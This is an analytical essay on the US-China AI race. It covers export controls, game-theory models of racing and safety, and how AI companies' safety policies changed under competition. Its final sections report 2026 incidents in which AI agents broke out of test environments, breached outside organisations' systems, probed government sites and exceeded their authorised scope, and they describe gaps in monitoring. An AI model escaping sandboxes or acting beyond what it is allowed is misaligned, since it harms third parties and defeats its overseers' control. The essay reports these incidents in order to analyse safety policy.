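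The record since 2022 doesn't settle the debate over the export controls. If the controls had worked as their designers hoped, Chinese models should have fallen further behind, and they haven't. Epoch estimates that they have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, and most estimates from 2026 are at or below that. Supporters can answer that the gap would have vanished without the controls, or that leaks in the controls have prevented a fair test. But critics can't prove their case either. Beijing set its goal of leading the world in AI in 2017, five years before the first chip ban, so it would probably have paid for a domestic chip industry anyway. It shows no sign of giving up that goal now that it can buy H200s.

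The disagreement is over how soon Huawei and SMIC can make good chips in large numbers, which depends heavily on chipmaking equipment, much of it from the Netherlands and Japan. Selling China chips but withholding the machines would weaken its incentive to replace Nvidia and make replacement harder. Withholding chips while the machines get through would strengthen that incentive and make replacement easier. The Senate bills that would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to match American restrictions are therefore at least as important as the dispute over the H200.

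Supporters of the chip controls have the better argument for the next year or two, because new factories take years to build, while a chip shortage disrupts training immediately. Individual models offer weak evidence for this view. The Chinese model reportedly trained on Huawei chips was about eight months behind, while the one allegedly trained on Blackwells was about five months behind. In the longer term, opponents could prove right that the controls delay China but make it a stronger competitor.

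### Will a Chinese laboratory take the lead?

After K3 appeared, some analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). scaling01 extended the trends on Artificial Analysis' index and forecast that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and that Chinese models as a group would pass American ones late that year. Extending the trends on Epoch's index gives no crossover, because Anthropic's scores are rising by 18 to 25 points a year, Z.AI's by 16 and Moonshot's by 14. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. Both forecasts assume that conditions stay as they were in July, before the rule on rented chips.

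A Chinese laboratory could well reach first place on a major leaderboard without being ahead overall. K3 has already reached first place on one for front-end code. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* therefore asks whether a Chinese model can reach the top of a major leaderboard and stay there long enough to change how markets see the contest. Companies can also train for public leaderboards, so even a long stay at the top would be weaker evidence than a good result on a private test.

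If their individual trends continue, Moonshot should match Mythos Preview's score around 23 December 2026 and Z.AI about a week later, though the margins of error extend into spring 2027. If neither has matched it by May 2027, the forward-looking gap will have grown to more than a year.

It would take more than one impressive release to show that the gap was closing for good. Chinese models would have to stay less than four months behind on Epoch's index, the smallest gap it has recorded, through several generations on both sides. They would have to do equally well on tests such as PortBench that their developers have never seen. They would also have to keep up after the rule on rented chips takes full effect, using hardware that China can make in quantity. Even then, the gap could have shrunk because the leaders had slowed down, since Amodei has promised to slow Anthropic's development of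 frontier models and OpenAI has pledged similar measures. The most convincing sign would be a major advance by a Chinese laboratory that American companies then had to copy.

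## Does racing make disaster more likely in theory?

A country that leads by a few months could use that time to make its AI safer, or it could hurry because any delay might let its rival overtake it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out which it would do. A modeller lists each player's options, puts a value on every result, and looks for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, though the result can still be bad for all of them.

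Nearly all models of the AI race assume that developers can move faster by taking less care. Rendall and colleagues defend this assumption. They also expect a race to leave less time for alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and to encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. If safety work also made AI more useful, speed and caution would conflict less, and most of the dangers these models predict would shrink.

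### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, regardless of the losers' precautions. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

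Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level S, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below S − Δ, so its own AI would succeed with a probability of at most S − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × S to the second team, where e is the level of enmity. These two values are equal at S = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

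The overall risk is the risk averaged over all possible capabilities. The figures below apply the paper's formulas with µ = 2, so the largest possible difference in ability is twice what a team gains by abandoning safety altogether.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
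| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a disaster requires a weak team to win, which happens only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, any two teams that are close in capability will cut corners, however strong they are. But Armstrong and colleagues also found that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low, and that extra teams can reduce the risk when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability.

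The percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies how laboratories compete. In the model, a team can abandon safety completely, but a real laboratory has customers, regulators and staff who would object long before that point. The team with the highest score also wins every time, while in practice luck affects who makes a discovery first.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is

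P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−m(k − k of rival))

where this e is the mathematical constant, and m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small advantage counts. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and over 99% if m is 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of victory.

Luck also affects whether openness makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In an example with high enmity, public information became more dangerous than private information once m rose above about 6.

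They illustrate the model with four episodes from history:

- The United States wrongly believed in the late 1950s that it was far behind in long-range missiles, and built more than 1,000 by 1965. In 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.
- Sputnik showed Washington in 1957 that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the Americans hurried to launch a satellite four months later.
- South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race.
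- Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because historians could explain each in other ways and a satellite launch carried no risk of a disaster affecting all states. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans and British could see how to build one, and they became more secretive and less cautious. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

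Today's AI race has features of both the open and the secret versions, since Americans can test China's open models closely but either side can hide unreleased ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If superintelligence comes from larger versions of current models, decisiveness should be high, and learning that the gap is only a few months could do more harm than good. If it requires an idea nobody has had yet, the race is less decisive and openness is safer.

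### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

People who think a race is unavoidable often argue that if their side doesn't build superintelligence, the other will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this reasoning wrongly treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking its own. In a trust game, by contrast, each side does best by matching what the other does, so each will hold back if it is confident that the other will.

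*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, shows what separates the two games. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. The countries have equal chances of being first if they move at the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

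A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B), and the slower country has a 25% chance of coming first (x). Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2, so mutual restraint is stable if c is above 2.

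In both games, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. This follows from the assumption that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second to accelerate adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations, and it matters a great deal because it rules out the possibility that a careful country could reduce the risk by winning.

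Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust game, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In their example, Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds itself, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not. If Washington considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it builds, because building carries the lower risk of the worst outcome. If it comes to believe that the chance of China going ahead is below 10%, holding back becomes the better choice. Better information about China could therefore change Washington's decision.

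Their conclusion depends on defensive realism, the assumption that states care above all about survival. A government that also wants to dominate can gain by racing even against a rival that has stopped, and if it wants dominance enough, the prisoner's dilemma returns. Trump's call for technological dominance suggests that survival is not Washington's only aim.

Katzke and Futerman have a better argument that the advantage of winning and the risk of losing control are linked. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think it could do so only by improving extremely fast, since rivals could match or sabotage slow progress. But fast improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control, and those methods might not work on a system far more capable than the ones they were designed for. An uncontrolled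 system that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. So anyone who thinks the winner's advantage is enormous should also think that losing control is more likely and more harmful. The argument is much weaker against someone who expects AI to bring gradual commercial and military gains, but that person has less reason to race to superintelligence.

Repeated play makes cooperation easier under some conditions. In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose a pace in each round, earn something from ordinary AI along the way, and may reach AGI before the next round. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, each country keeps to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. If AGI is probably many rounds away and both countries earn more at the baseline pace than when both accelerate, the threat of losing those future earnings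 can keep both at that pace. As AGI gets closer, there are fewer earnings left to lose and the final prize counts for more, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate along the way and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### How bad must losing control be before a country would pause?

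Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how much a country would have to fear losing control of AI before it preferred to pause out of self-interest. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. A third, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the article by Rendall and colleagues. The assumptions deserve more suspicion than the algebra, which anyone can check.

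Two countries each choose to race or pause, and five quantities determine what they should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is 0 when the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely, which the model sets at 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker country wins.
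- The safety level, s, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a victory by a racing country has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe.

A country receives 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely, and −C in a catastrophe. If both choose the same strategy, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ/σ)

A country that races while the other pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. Roussel and colleagues then find the costs at which pausing and racing are equally good. If Q is the rival's chance of winning when both follow the same strategy, a country should pause

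- alongside a rival that pauses, if C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × Q − 1
- even if its rival races, if C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), the boost is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, so a country racing against an equally capable one that has paused wins 82% of the time. The thresholds below are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses whatever its rival does, when C is above |
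|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | any cost | 1.35 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.4 |

The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds", three of which apply when the countries are level. If the cost is below about 1.6, they are in Preemption, where both race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Trust, where they may both pause or both race. With a cost of 3, for example, a country whose rival pauses has an expected payoff of 0.50 if it also pauses and 0.33 if it races. If its rival races, its expected payoff is −0.03 if it also races and −0.19 if it pauses. Above about 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

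The fourth world, Subversion, requires a capability gap. With a lead of 0.2 and a cost of 3, the leader pauses even though its rival is racing. It still wins 62% of the time, and racing would add unnecessary risk. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader could end this by offering the laggard an incentive to stop. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side is better off keeping it.

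A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. At parity, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 while W stays at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a lower chance of victory.

Whether a government wants to pause depends on how much worse than defeat it thinks a catastrophe would be. The threshold of 1.6 may sound low for an event that could kill everyone because it measures catastrophe relative to defeat. When the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0, so 1.6 means that the drop from losing to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from winning to losing. A government that thinks Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction puts this ratio at 0 and should race at parity, however much it fears extinction. Armstrong and colleagues make the same assumption at maximum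 enmity, which is one reason why their model so often ends in disaster.

The model's "pause" is also milder than a real moratorium. In the formulas, somebody still wins when both countries pause, and wins safely, so the model compares careful development with hasty development. Under a moratorium, nobody would have superintelligence. A government that likes the present balance of power might prefer that to an even chance of losing everything, but one that wants cures and economic growth from superintelligence might not.

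Finally, Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that pauses carries no risk and one that races carries a 15% risk. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, 38 to 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But the surveys measure the overall danger researchers see in advanced AI, not how much racing adds to it. If careful development still carried a 10% risk, racing would add only five percentage points, and the case for pausing would be weaker.

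### Can competition make the outcome safer?

The most common safety argument for staying ahead of China is that a lead could give the United States time to be careful. The models support part of this argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, more capable states take more precautions when each state knows only its own capability.

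Roussel and colleagues' formulas also show how the lead affects total risk. These figures again assume s = 0.85, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and a cost of 3.

| Lead | What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.13 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 5.7% |
| 0.4 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 1.1% |

In the model, a large lead is much safer than a race between equals, but more dangerous than a pause by equals who trust each other. If equal rivals would end up racing more than 38% of the time, a lead of 0.2 is safer than equality. A lead of about 0.13 is especially dangerous because the laggard is desperate enough to race even if the leader pauses, and the leader is not secure enough to pause while the laggard races. No one knows how to convert a lead in months into these units, so we can't use the model to determine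 whether the present American lead is of the dangerous size or the safe one.

How a country gets its lead also matters. If it pulls ahead by cutting corners on safety, it takes the risk that the lead was supposed to avoid. Slowing the rival down, as export controls aim to do, doesn't require cutting corners, but it may increase enmity, which makes the rival more willing to take risks.

For that reason, it can sometimes be safer for the laggard to catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it draws level with the leader. A highly hostile laggard that is close behind gambles on it early, so the shared danger falls if it catches up. An American who believes that Beijing is highly hostile and only a few months behind can't assume that a slightly longer lead would make the world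 safer.

Competitors might also restrain one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose progress brings a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each can stop for good at any time. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and follow. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both race until disaster strikes in some equilibria. If each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. Greater transparency does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

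*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow, pause and restart AI development while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can advance no faster than safety research without government enforcement. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

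This is less encouraging once one puts in some numbers. Suppose that racing would increase both firms' profits by 30% a year, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Under the formulas in the September paper, the firms would do better by pacing together only if the chance of disaster were above roughly 14% a year. The firms tolerate this much danger because they count a catastrophe only as lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms that cared about the wider harm would show restraint sooner. They think the results might apply to the United States and China, and one hopes that governments value their citizens' lives more highly than a company values its future earnings.

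These models also help to explain why advice about openness conflicts. Openness can provoke a sprint by revealing how capable a rival is, but it also makes it safe to stop if it reveals that the rival has stopped. Inspectors who check whether a laboratory has paused will also find out how far it has got, so it may be hard to reassure a rival without also provoking it. Negotiators of any moratorium would need to consider whether governments could solve this problem.

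Another argument for haste is that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while laboratories were forbidden to train larger models. When the ban ended, or somebody broke it, a developer could use all this progress at once, and AI might advance by several generations in a few months. Steady development would let people adapt in smaller steps and learn from mistakes while the systems were still weak. None of the formal models includes this effect. The argument is a serious objection to a short pause on training alone, but it has less force against a pause that also limits chip production or lasts long enough for safety research to make real progress. Racing also leads investors to fund more chips and better algorithms, so it could cause the same sharp jump sooner.

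Haste might also slow the race. Abraham and colleagues note that faster development could cause minor accidents, which might turn the public against AI and reduce the advantage of going first. Relying on this would be risky, because the first serious accidents might not be small.

### What the models leave out

Several models let each country choose only once, but governments can change course, and their best choice may depend on how near the finish is. *To regulate or not* (2019) therefore treats AI development as a series of rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster and save money, and distinguishes races that end within a few rounds from longer ones. The race also doesn't have to end when one country wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the country that came second could go on to build its own superintelligence, with whatever precautions it chose. The winner's caution would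 then protect the world only if the winner could also stop the loser or persuade it to be careful.

These models also assume that the players know the stakes. Real governments disagree about whether loss of control is possible, and each has to guess what the other believes. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in the AI Prospects newsletter, points out that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. If Washington rated the harm from losing control at 10 and Beijing rated it at 1, calculations that assume both sides use the same figure would not apply to either of them.

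People may not follow the calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid but unsafe kind, without knowing when the game would end. The maximum risk to an unsafe player was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The size of the risk influenced their choices, but so did early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the results do not show how people would treat a danger they impose on everyone.

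Most models treat each state as a single decision-maker. But a president facing an election may value a victory this year more than a safer world in ten years, and military planners, scientists and diplomats in the same government can judge the same uncertainty differently. Roussel and colleagues call these contests within countries "nested games" and leave them for future work.

Two-player models of Washington and Beijing also leave out competition between companies within each country. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many developers, the least cautious one may determine the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

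The leading company's closest rival may be in the same city. A six-month lead over China does little to help an American laboratory slow down if another American laboratory is two weeks behind. The formula from *Racing to the precipice* extends to this case if enmity is allowed to differ between rivals. The leader's safety then depends on the rival with the lowest value of distance behind the leader divided by enmity. A Chinese rival that is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1 limits the leader's safety to 0.4. An American rival with an enmity of only 0.25 imposes the same limit if it is 0.1 behind, and a stricter one if it is closer. An agreement between the two governments would remove this domestic pressure only if each could also restrain its own companies.

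## Has competition made AI developers less careful so far?

Formal models of the race predict that a developer with a close rival will take fewer precautions. That prediction can now be compared with the record of several American companies, which have published safety policies since 2023 and rewritten them with competitors in mind. Competition has clearly weakened the companies' promises, though its effect on their behaviour is harder to judge. AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, but both companies also delayed training new models, which put them at some disadvantage.

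### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would need stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

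Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list on its own. The lists differ most for the most powerful systems. Once AI can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year, Anthropic thinks every developer should have to make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review.

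Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of rivalry it expected, so the change is not evidence that it had already trained or released a model it thought unsafe.

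Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post that accompanied the policy. The company had found its thresholds hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Competition was still prominent in what the company told reporters. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

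Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had said it might adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with a High level of dangerous capability, and during development too for models with a Critical level. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause allowing adjustments.

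| Company | Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, after confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment and judging that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm |
| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delays until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
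| Anthropic | All competitors with such models can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their precautions, and delays until it can |
| Anthropic | One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is level with a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the formal models. Its commitment to be careful while it has a "significant" lead resembles the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the precipice*, where safety rises with the size of the lead. The company does not define "significant". Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the appendix that contains these commitments.

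OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which makes its conditions stricter than critics sometimes acknowledge. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. According to The Decoder, an internal safety group makes recommendations under the framework, and management makes the final decision.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. He thinks the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong. His assessment is fair. A company that drops a promise because it would be bound at an inconvenient moment has shown that the promise was unreliable. Anthropic says it considered and rejected the alternative of defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they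 would be easy to meet, which outsiders might not have noticed.

Competition has also made some companies more careful. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which firms would copy each other's safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Some firms also adopted filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it could implement its version "at reasonable costs". Rivals seem willing to copy precautions that are cheap and visible. The promises they made conditional are about delay, the precaution that would set them back most in a race.

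### China as an argument against regulation

A law that bound every American developer would remove much of the problem Anthropic describes, because no company would lose ground to an American rival by obeying it. Competition with China is one of the main arguments against such a law. Transformer found that OpenAI used this argument in its submission on the government's AI Action Plan. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the part such companies play in the US-China AI race, and its subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers".

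It is easier to show that companies cite China to argue for fewer rules than to show that this changes policy. The Trump administration wanted fewer rules and American dominance for its own reasons, and might have chosen the same course even if no company had mentioned China. Evidence of influence would be officials withdrawing support for a proposal after a company raised the Chinese threat, or a government plan repeating a passage from a company's submission.

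The political climate affects company policy. Anthropic wrote in February that it had rewritten its own rules partly because American policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Fear of China can therefore weaken a company's precautions indirectly, by discouraging federal rules. Without those rules, each company worries about its American competitors.

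The argument hasn't stopped all regulation. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But this requirement does little to stop a company from weakening its plan. Also, not all the companies oppose regulation. Anthropic recommends in its policy that outside bodies decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough, and that countries harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

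On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, but it could help if the auditors let each company see that its American rivals were taking comparable precautions. It doesn't apply to Chinese developers, so it doesn't address the argument that taking more precautions would let China get ahead.

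### Did haste cause the agent incidents?

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other frontier laboratories escaped their safeguards during testing. Also that July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

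The best-documented case, and one of the mildest, occurred at OpenAI on 20 September. An agent was assigned to find obscure information in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. When its searches failed, it tested the restrictions, found a way around them and reached a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic cut-off failed and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

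Some evidence points to corner-cutting. OpenAI admitted in August that it had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not all the training and other runs in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was never under this kind of monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the runs it watches, so if those runs took half of a laboratory's compute, monitoring would take another tenth of the total. This gives a company in a hurry a reason to leave some runs unmonitored. The Decoder had already covered reports in the spring of 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

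None of this proves that haste caused the breaches. OpenAI said it left some runs unmonitored because it thought them less risky, which could have been an honest mistake. The September case is harder to blame on haste alone, because it happened after OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and spent longer than that strengthening its defences. The company had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the internet, an error that engineers with no deadline could also have made. Showing that haste was the immediate cause would require evidence such as a warning that managers overruled to save time, or a test cancelled to meet a launch date. OpenAI's account of August contains neither, though a company has little reason to volunteer such details.

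The general pace of development is a more convincing explanation than any particular deadline. Models became good at breaking out of their test environments before developers had learned to build better ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company set its strongest models to attack its new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. If the industry had moved more slowly, developers would have had more time to find these weaknesses before their models could exploit them.

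### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It announced a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company described the "great cost and delays" to its research.

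The Hugging Face breach was one reason. The other was Astra, a new model that had not taken part in the breach. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber skills, at which a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework calls for safeguards during development at that level, and OpenAI kept many Astra runs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. The voluntary policy therefore had some effect, even though OpenAI had many commercial reasons to ignore it.

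The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped the run in which the agent had reached the chatbot, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI was shelving a public release planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release.

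Other developers slowed down too. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

These decisions are evidence against a simple prediction that close rivals never slow down. OpenAI acted more cautiously than its competitor clause required, and Anthropic delayed training even though it had dropped its pledge to do so months earlier. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

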